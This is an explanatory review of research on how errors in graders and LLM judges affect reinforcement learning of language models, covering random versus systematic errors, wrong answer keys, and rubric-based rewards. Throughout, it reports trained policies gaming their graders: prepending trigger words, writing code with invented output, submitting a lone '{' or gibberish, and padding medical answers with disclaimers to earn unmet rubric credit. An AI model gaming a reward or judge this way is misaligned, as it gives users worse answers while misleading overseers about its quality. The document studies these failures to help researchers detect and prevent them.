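To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight answers and no drift penalty. They took the true verdicts from unit tests, then flipped some at random to produce chosen error rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before this training, Qwen solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

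| *J* | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The row for 0.7 has the same error rates as the worked example, and its policy gained 5.8 points, 73% of the 8.0 gained with perfect verdicts. The change of direction at zero also matched the prediction, though the collapse at −0.1 may have a second cause. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models wrote longer answers, and the training software gave no reward to answers over the length limit, which added false rejects.

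All the runs stopped after the same number of steps, when the noisy policies were still behind, so they don't establish that noisy training eventually catches up.

### Why false accepts cost more at equal *J*

Of the two judges with a *J* of 0.3, the one that made only false rejects raised accuracy by 3.2 points, and the one that made only false accepts raised it by 1.8. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to the last phase of training in their model, but that phase predicts the opposite result. In it, the share of bad answers shrinks as 1/*t*² if there are no false rejects and as 1/*t* if there are some, so the judge that made only false accepts should have done better. The last phase also describes a policy whose answers are nearly all good, whereas the accuracy of these policies never reached 21%.

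The spread of the verdicts is a better explanation. When only 12.8% of answers are good, the judge with false accepts accepts 74% of all answers and the judge with false rejects accepts 4%. The standard deviations of their verdicts are 0.44 and 0.19, so *J*/σ is 0.68 and 1.56 respectively. In large groups, the second judge's signal would be more than twice as strong. If all prompts are equally difficult, it is only about 25% stronger in groups of eight, because the second judge rejects all eight answers 73% of the time, which leaves no signal.

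The same formula implies that false rejects distort training more than false accepts when more than half of the answers are good. False rejects then bring the acceptance rate closer to one half, while false accepts move it further away. A second experiment by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues fits this prediction. They trained policies with GRPO and flipped either a quarter of the correct verdicts on good programs or a quarter of those on bad ones, which kept *J* the same in both cases. Most of the policy's programs passed the tests, and false rejects distorted training more. On the true tests, the policy's own answers scored 0.608 with false rejects and 0.696 with perfect verdicts.

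On unseen problems, the policy trained with false rejects scored 1.9 points lower than the one trained with false accepts, but the uncertainty range runs from 5.1 points lower to 1.0 higher. The rule that false accepts are worse therefore holds for imitation but not for group-relative training, at least when errors are random. It is most likely to apply on hard problems, where most answers are bad.

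### When every answer gets the same verdict

A group with equal scores teaches the policy nothing, whether or not the scores are right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how much other groups teach when the judge can only accept or reject. If the judge accepts *k* of *G* answers, the update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}\big)$$

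where the terms in brackets are the average directions that would make the accepted and the rejected answers more likely. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of eight it is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 when the judge accepts a single answer, and 0 when the verdicts are unanimous.

If the judge accepts each answer with probability *m*, all *G* verdicts agree with probability

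$$m^G + (1-m)^G$$

In a group of eight answers, the chance that all get the same score is under 1% when the pass rate *m* is 50% and 66% when it is 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no training signal. Larger groups help most on difficult prompts. A prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 answers to provide 95% of the signal from a very large group, while one with a 5% success rate needs 69. A training method called DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples others in their place.

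When every answer in a group gets the same verdict, the policy learns nothing from that group, which is a loss only if the group contains both good and bad answers. In the worked example, this loss occurs in only 0.3% of groups because the mistakes are independent. But a checker that doesn't recognize a particular way of writing fractions may reject every correct answer in a group, and the policy then learns nothing from a prompt it can partly solve. Xin found unanimous verdicts in about 65% of groups, but most of these probably came from prompts that were very easy or very hard for the model.

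Random errors also create differences where there are none. If all eight answers are bad, the judge in the example still accepts at least one of them 83% of the time. If all eight are good, it rejects at least one 57% of the time. The resulting updates favor no particular kind of answer on average, but each one moves the policy in an arbitrary direction. In the GRPO experiment by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 48.8% of groups were unanimous under perfect verdicts and so gave no signal. False rejects cut this share to 14.1%, and false accepts cut it to 36.7%, so a drop in unanimous groups doesn't necessarily mean that the judge has become more informative.

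### Errors in graded scores

To keep groups from tying, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends a reward that varies whenever answers differ in quality and doesn't reduce partial credit to pass or fail. But graded scores can be wrong in more ways than a yes-or-no verdict. Write the judge's score for answer *i* as its true quality *u<sub>i</sub>*, plus a constant bias *c*, a random error *ε<sub>i</sub>*, and a bonus *w* for some feature *f<sub>i</sub>* that has nothing to do with quality. After subtracting the group mean, what remains is

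$$(u_i - \bar u) + (\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon) + w\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

A judge that scores every answer two points too high trains the same policy as an accurate one. The size of the bias can even differ between prompts, as long as it is the same for all answers to one prompt. The exception is at the ends of the scale, where a generous judge may have to give 10 both to an answer that deserves 8 and to one that deserves 10. Stretching the scale makes no difference either, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores. *RecurSE* (2026), which trains a judge with scores from 0 to 4, likewise calls the numeric range immaterial. It says that only the ranking within the group counts, but the relative distances between scores count too, so a judge that exaggerates one gap still changes the update.

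Random error averages out over many groups but can reverse the sign of an advantage in any one of them. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often an answer whose quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean gets an advantage with the correct sign:

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

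Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of true quality within the group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. In a group of eight, the sign is correct 98% of the time at an SNR of 4, 86% at 1, and 70% at 0.25. Noise also increases the spread that GRPO divides by. At an SNR of 1, this leaves about 71% of the signal in large groups. A *J* below 1 causes a similar loss.

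Dividing by the spread becomes a problem when the answers are equally good. Suppose seven answers score 7.0 and one scores 7.1 by chance. The last answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer among eight. Without the division, its advantage would be less than 0.1. A judge with a fine scale seldom leaves a group tied, but some of the differences in its scores are noise, and GRPO gives them advantages as large as real differences would get.

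The size of these errors depends partly on how an answer presents its content. Zheng, Yang and colleagues made 55 versions of each of 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, changing the order or wording but not the plan itself. Three LLM judges scored every version from 1 to 10. For medium- and high-quality plans for eight people, the scores of equivalent versions had a variance of 1.10, or a standard deviation of about one point, compared with a variance of 0.42 when the judges scored an identical text several times. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave an identical text the same score, but its scores for equivalent versions varied more than average, so repeating the judgment and averaging would not have revealed this error.

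If the judge consistently prefers one presentation, the error belongs to the last term of the formula, and training doesn't average it out. Suppose four answers deserve a 6 and four deserve a 7, and the judge adds two points for a closing summary, which only two of the weaker answers have. Those two score 8, one point above the group's mean of 7, while the better answers are exactly at the mean, so the policy learns to write summaries. Once all its answers have one, the bonus cancels and the scores again differ only by quality, but the policy keeps writing summaries because nothing in the reward discourages it.

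An accept-or-reject judge can have the same flaw even when its *J* is high. In the worked example, suppose the 20% of bad answers that the judge accepts are exactly those with a certain opening phrase. The overall error rates are unchanged and *J* is still 0.7. But a bad answer with that opening always passes, so its reward is 0.625 above the mean, compared with an average of 0.525 for a good answer. Training therefore reinforces the bad answer more strongly than a correct one. Since the policy can start any answer with the phrase, a judge with a good *J* can still cause a collapse.

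## When do judge errors slow training, and when do they ruin it?

Random judge errors mostly slow training. Errors can ruin training when the policy can write something that makes the judge accept a wrong answer, especially if writing it interferes with solving the problem. The clearest evidence comes from arithmetic, mathematics and programming, where researchers can compare the policy's true accuracy with its reward.

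An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, as when a program flips a random 20% of verdicts. It is *systematic* if its probability also depends on the question or on some feature of the answer. A checker that rejects every answer written as a fraction makes systematic errors. The policy can't predict random errors, but it can learn to avoid systematic false rejects and may learn to exploit systematic false accepts.

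### One task with many faulty graders

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of each kind of error by adding it to an otherwise perfect grader. They trained two base models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps, with four answers per question and new questions at every step. The table shows how often each trained model solved a new problem on the first attempt.

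| Error in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any number within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
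| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of these errors as a delay, which is consistent with the *J* model. But in the run where half of OLMo's correct answers were rejected, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped, and the experiment doesn't establish that it would have caught up.

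Systematic false rejects did little harm because the policy learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it gave almost no reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved, though later than usual. The policy can avoid false rejects only if it has another way to express the answer, so it learns nothing about a topic if the grader rejects everything on it.

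Systematic false accepts were much worse. When the grader accepted near misses, accuracy rose at first and then plateaued well below normal. By about step 50 the grader was accepting almost all wrong answers, because the policy had learned to get close enough to pass. Nearly every answer then earned the full reward, so there was almost no difference in reward for the policy to learn from.

The grader treated the two trigger words identically, but they had very different effects. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of its answer and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", it learned the whole style of answer in which that word tends to occur, and began to write computer code followed by a made-up output. It couldn't run the code, so the final number was arbitrary and accuracy fell to almost zero.

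### Whether the policy finds the flaw

Two properties of a trigger largely determined its effect: how often it appeared in the model's answers before training, and whether those answers tended to be right. Egashira and colleagues measure the second with the *conditional advantage*

$$C(t) = \mathrm{mean}\big(A^*_i \;:\; \text{answer } i \text{ contains } t\big)$$

where *t* is the trigger and *A\*<sub>i</sub>* is the advantage that answer *i* would get from a perfect grader. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average.

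Researchers tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers for OLMo, each in its own training run. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers before this training. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes.

| Phrase the grader always accepts | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
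| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with correct answers became more common and led to a plateau. "Let me verify" and "Reason step by" were both associated with wrong answers. "Let me verify" was comparatively rare, so the policy stopped using it and trained almost normally. "Reason step by" was more than twice as common, and the policy in that run ended up repeating the instructions from its prompt over and over instead of solving the problem.

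One way to explain the difference is by whether correct solutions or the trigger spreads first. Correct answers and wrong answers with the trigger both earn 1, while other wrong answers earn 0. Training makes both kinds of rewarded answer more common until almost every answer in a group earns 1. The advantages are then zero, and accuracy stays roughly where it is. The flaw therefore does little damage if correct solutions spread first, but if the trigger spreads first and brings bad solutions with it, the rewards no longer push the policy to recover.

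When the grader accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half of the time, those answers earned 0.5 on average, while correct ones still earned 1. The policy didn't exploit the flaw, and training was only slightly slower than normal. When the grader accepted them 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy first fell as if it would collapse, then began to recover after about step 100.

The starting model matters too. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect on it. But it did worse than the base models with most graders that accepted near misses. It could already get close to the right number, and its accuracy collapsed, whereas theirs leveled off.

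The error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome, because few answers may contain the trigger early on. A grader with a lower initial error rate can even produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the right number with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided grader made fewer mistakes at the start but led to a worse final policy, probably because its errors taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

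Policies also find judge flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which phrases announcing a solution easily swayed the LLM judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 10 training runs differed only in their random seeds, and 5 of them collapsed, mostly to empty answers, so chance can determine whether a policy finds a ruinous flaw before training ends.

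### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Two papers from 2026 reach conclusions that seem to conflict. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. They corrupted the test results during training, then used uncorrupted results to measure the share of tests the models passed on 90 other problems.

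In the main experiment, each error reversed the results of all 16 answers to a question at once, and whether an error occurred was decided at random each time the question came up. Averaged over two late checkpoints, Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 without errors. It lost less than one point at error rates up to 20%, and 2.0 points at 30%. These losses are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The damage was clear at higher rates, where the best score of a run fell by 8.3 points at 40% and by 30.1 points at 50%.

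Reversing a whole group is an unusually mild kind of error. It turns the group's advantages *A* into exactly −*A*, so at an error rate of *p* the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

When an error reverses a whole group of answers, the update is either fully right or fully wrong, and the right updates outweigh the wrong ones on average as long as the error rate *p* is below one half. Independent errors on individual answers or test results also change the order of answers within a group. At an error rate of 10%, reversing whole groups lowered Qwen's best score from 0.900 to 0.891, reversing individual answers lowered it to 0.864, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.854. Most of these comparisons use only one or two runs per setting.

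Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys instead of random flips. They started with an existing set of math problems whose keys came from supposedly incorrect solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After checking the keys with GPT-5 models and human reviewers, they removed the 16.4% of problems whose keys were actually correct and trained the same Qwen model on the remaining 12,769.

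A policy trained with every answer key wrong scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on harder competition problems. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Its average reward, however, was 149% higher than with correct keys. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". The wrong keys were mistakes the model already tended to make, so it could easily reproduce them and had little incentive to explore other solutions.

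The disagreement arises partly because some errors are random and others follow the model's own mistakes. Random grading errors reward different answers each time, so their effects tend to cancel out, whereas a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer and rejects the correct one every time the question comes up. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't cover persistent errors of this kind.

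But the two papers also mean different things by an error rate. If half of the answer keys are wrong, the other half still give perfect verdicts. Suppose a share *p* of the keys is wrong, and each wrong key matches a share *e* of the policy's wrong answers. Averaged over all questions, *J* is then

$$(1-p) - pe$$

With *p* at 50% and *e* at 20%, *J* is 0.4. Flipping half of all verdicts makes *J* zero. The losses measured at 50% fit these values. Wrong keys lowered MATH-500 scores by a little over 3 points, while flipped verdicts lowered scores on the Python problems by 30 points. At low error rates the findings are close. Zhu and Kang report a loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys, which is within the uncertainty of the results that Plesner and colleagues call good enough.

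Random integers were worse answer keys than the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang used them, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. A random key almost never matches the model's answer, so the few rewards probably went to lucky guesses. Since the two papers also used different tasks and models, we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from the type of error. The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues are better evidence because they changed only the grader.

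Human mistakes in answer keys can harm training just as much. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a popular data set for turning questions into database queries and corrected 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Changes to the training algorithm meant to compensate for errors gave no consistent improvement.

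### Checkers and judges with an answer key

Real graders make more than one kind of error. Huang and colleagues compared a rule-based checker alone with combinations of the checker and an LLM judge. The judge saw only answers the checker had rejected, and could restore their reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on three data sets and recorded the best result of each run. The first two columns give average scores on six math tests, and the third gives scores on a graduate-level science test.

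| Grader | First math set | Second math set | General science set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Checker + judge without special training | 57.3 | – | – |
| Checker + judge trained by other researchers | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Checker + judge trained by Huang and colleagues | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| (Policy before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |

False rejects therefore do more than slow training. The policy trained with the checker alone was still behind after further training, especially in science, where the checker rejected more than half of the correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise finds that a strong model-based grader matters more in training as answers get harder to verify.

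The judge in the fourth row was more accurate than the untrained model it came from, but policies learned to exploit its errors. On the first math set, the judge's rewards jumped after about 450 steps, while the rewards from GPT-4o, the reference grader, fell steeply. The policy had started submitting a single character such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish. On the science set, the policy ended slightly below its starting point.

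Huang and colleagues then tested judges directly with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers to 471 problems. Their trained judge accepted 35% of answers that opened with a claim to be correct, up from 21.7% before training. Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were much harder to fool. Two such judges, called xVerify, accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in each of the six main types. When they used the larger xVerify judge in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the reference grader's.

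They suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the judge. Size can't explain the difference, since the smaller xVerify has only half a billion parameters, but the judges' different training data might. Written reasoning didn't always lead to exploitation. The judge in the third row writes out its reasoning and accepted up to 28.5% of the manipulative answers, yet the policies trained with it improved on all three data sets. A policy can exploit a flaw only if it finds it, and Huang and colleagues warn that stronger policies might find flaws that theirs missed.

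Accuracy still matters when the differences between judges are large. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench*, a test in which a judge compares each of 2,000 human-labeled answers with a reference answer. They then used five of the graders they had tested to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems. The graders that scored 92.0% and 94.8% on the test improved the policy, and those that scored 81.1% or below made it worse. The threshold that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from these experiments.

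This decline is hard to explain with random errors. Half of the test answers are correct, so a judge's *J* is twice its accuracy minus one. That gives 0.62 for the judge at 81.1% and 0.22 for the weakest, at 61.0%. Random errors at these levels should have slowed the policy's improvement without reversing it. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to bias in the rewards, which fits the evidence on systematic errors. Their study used a single policy and no judge between 81% and 92%, so it can't establish a precise threshold.

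A judge's accuracy also depends on its task. Qwen3-4B, the judge that scored 92.0% with a reference answer, scored only 74.4% without one. Plesner and colleagues gave the same model the harder task of reading a program and predicting whether it would pass each unit test. With this judge, the policy's score rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.704 early in training, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when the tests actually ran. Each of these judges was used in only one run.

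### Wrong rewards that did little harm

Systematic false accepts don't always damage the policy. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the gaps in a popular set of unit tests. A wrong program that the tests miss passes every time, and these errors reward only bad answers.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 Python tasks in two groups of runs. One group used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, with five runs of 400 steps in each group. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, including a 1.5-point margin for deciding whether the original tests were meaningfully worse.

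The original tests inflated the policy's reward by 8.37 points, but the policy was only 0.20 points worse on held-out tasks. The upper limit for this gap was 0.75 points, well inside the margin. Some of the extra reward was legitimate, because the larger test set also contains mistakes. But an audit of all 2,821 rewarded answers that had failed the extra tests confirmed 47.6% as wrong, weighted by how often each answer occurred.

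The policy apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. Wrong programs that passed the tests were as common in the first steps as later, and the untrained model already wrote them. Each gap was specific to its task, so no single word or symbol could get wrong programs accepted on every task. The original tests also still accepted correct programs, whereas a wrong answer key rejects the correct answer. These differences probably explain why the damage was much smaller than in the experiments by Zhu and Kang.

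Two other model families also showed no measurable harm on held-out tasks. All three models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang leaves open whether larger models or longer training would lead to exploitation.

### Gains from random rewards

Experiments with faulty graders are hard to interpret because some models improve even when the rewards contain no information. Gupta and Joshi report that in the 2025 study *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards. It gained 29.1 points with correct rewards. A researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that the grader was reasonably good.

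Researchers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training makes these Qwen models retrieve answers they had memorized, which would inflate their scores on well-known tests. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links the effect of random rewards to the clipping rule in the training algorithm and argues that the updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are. The paper also notes that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt wording. Leaving out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box can change the starting score considerably, and therefore the apparent gain.

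Before any training in the arithmetic experiments, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the problems with the normal amount of randomness in its output and 53.3% with less. Training that makes the answers less varied could therefore raise measured accuracy without teaching the model any arithmetic. The 64.3% plateau with "Certainly" is 43.7 percentage points above the first figure but only 11 above the second.

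Zhu and Kang dispute the related claim from *Spurious Rewards* that wrong answer keys work almost as well as correct ones, because some of the supposedly wrong keys were right. Their experiment with random integers as keys doesn't test the claim about random rewards, because a random integer almost never matches the policy's answer, while a coin flip rewards half of all answers.

The effect also depends on how far a model's initial training has progressed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied random and correct rewards to successive checkpoints of a model. Early checkpoints hardly improved with either. Later ones improved with correct rewards but only slightly with random ones. At still later checkpoints, some runs reached high accuracy with random rewards alone. The paper suggests that the model already had the ability by then, and that reward training only made it easier to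 draw on.

To show that a faulty grader teaches something, the trained policy therefore has to beat more than the untrained model. Useful comparisons are a policy trained on random rewards and one rewarded only for the right format. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the test results for half of all groups, those results carried no useful signal on average, yet the policy's best score averaged 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training. Their grader also penalized answers without a proper code block, and the errors left this penalty intact, so the policy could have improved just by learning the format.

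### How few models the evidence covers

Most of this research uses Qwen models, which may tolerate errors unusually well. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though *J* was still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also report that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues, depending strongly on the model. Some of that drop may come from the training setup, which left out clipping.

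Most of the policies in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and found the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse, but had the resources for only 250 training steps. Zhu and Kang's database experiments included much larger models, but tested only errors in the answer keys, not a judge that the policy could learn to fool.

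## What happens when the judge scores open-ended answers against a rubric?

A policy trained on rubric scores learns to meet more of the rubric's criteria, but its answers can get worse in ways the rubric doesn't measure. The policy can also learn to earn credit for criteria it hasn't met. Both problems are hard to see because open-ended questions have no answer key. Researchers therefore compare the training judge with stronger judges, or add a known flaw to the judge and check whether the policy learns to exploit it.

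### Verdict errors and rubric errors

A *verdict error* is a wrong decision about whether an answer meets a criterion. A *rubric error* is a fault in the rubric itself, such as a criterion that is wrong, badly worded or missing. Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge fixes only verdict errors. Even a perfect judge would still reward answers for meeting a faulty rubric.

A medical question in *Rubrics as Rewards* shows the difference between a verdict error and a rubric error. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, because rapid correction can cause harm. The rubric has seven criteria, whose weights add up to 5.3 under the paper's weighting scheme. One criterion, with a weight of 0.7, requires an explanation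 of why the first dose is only partial. If the judge marks this criterion as met for an answer that recommends 150 without explaining why, the verdict error raises the score by 0.13. If the answer also makes a false claim about another drug, even a perfect judge leaves the score unchanged, which is a rubric error because no criterion covers the claim.

The same rubric contains a badly worded criterion, "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". The weighting scheme gives points for meeting such items, on the assumption that they describe the absence of a fault, but this one describes a fault. A judge that took the wording literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

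Wrong criteria in a rubric can do much more damage than missing ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the criteria reduced scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics lowered them only gradually.

### Writing the rubric from a reference answer

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model reads a reference answer to each training question and writes a rubric of seven or eight criteria on average. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. GPT-4o-mini then scores Qwen2.5-7B's answers against the rubric, and GRPO trains Qwen2.5-7B on those scores. Training worked best when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

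To measure the value of the reference answer, the researchers trained on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested on 1,000 others. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria.

| Basis for the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
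| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Adding either a rubric or a reference answer to a plain rating gains about eight points, and adding both gains 12. A reference answer helps partly because it contains knowledge that the rubric writer lacks. Among rubrics written without reference answers, GPT-4o's led to the highest policy score, 34.2%. Any mistakes in a reference answer also carry over into a rubric based on it.

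In a separate comparison, policies scored 37.2% both with and without pitfall criteria. The paper suggests that useful pitfall criteria have to anticipate the policy's likely mistakes, which is hard for a model to do.

GPT-4o-mini graded the policies in both training and the main evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would also have scored higher in that evaluation. But the method also raised scores on a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to plain ratings, so judge errors can't explain all of the improvement.

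### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a later study by some of the same researchers at Scale AI, used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the stronger one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science questions, once with each judge, and kept the training settings the same across all four runs. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

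Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% of both. On the medical criteria, 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts were false accepts and 6.8% were false rejects. These percentages are shares of all its verdicts, so its *J* is lower than the 0.83 you would get by treating them as error rates.

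Every 25 steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They then calculated how much of this new credit the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, n_k\, u_k}{\sum_k w_k\, n_k}$$

Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of a criterion, *n<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the credit is new, and *u<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet the criterion. The sums cover 300 test prompts.

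With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and 19% and 28% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, showed the same rise of about 25 points as the 7-billion-parameter policy.

The 65% applies only to new credit, so it doesn't mean that most of the policy's total score was false. Some of the rise may also have a harmless cause. A judge that scores unmet criteria inconsistently will credit a few of them by chance at every check, and these errors make up a larger share of new credit once real improvement slows.

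Other measurements do suggest exploitation. On medical tasks, the weak judge's scores for the policy trained with it kept rising until the end of training, but the panel's scores for that policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then leveled off. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the same policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

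The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge was wrong to give credit in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a match on the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

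The untrained policy could already write much better answers if it saw the rubric. With the medical criteria in its prompt, it scored 0.75 with the panel, twice the best score it reached through training with the weak judge when the criteria weren't in the prompt. The researchers used this to build a warning signal that doesn't need a panel. They measured how probable the policy's rubric-guided answers were without the rubric in the prompt. In every run, this probability peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of the run.

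### Better rubric scores, worse answers

The strong judge did not solve the problem of rubric errors. A panel of three models compared medical answers from the policy before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it judged without them.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without rubrics gave these average ratings:

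| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% was on criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and contained more false claims.

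This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics for comparison. The judges without rubrics were also instructed to rate conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer over a long list with several mistakes, which probably counted against the trained policy. No human graders made the comparison. Still, each of the three judges preferred the untrained policy, on 68% to 73% of prompts.

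A stronger judge still reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

Even if the criteria and the judge's verdicts are right, the way the reward combines those verdicts can cause problems. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore compares a plain weighted sum with a reward that gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them.

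### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one known bias at a time. Their reward is

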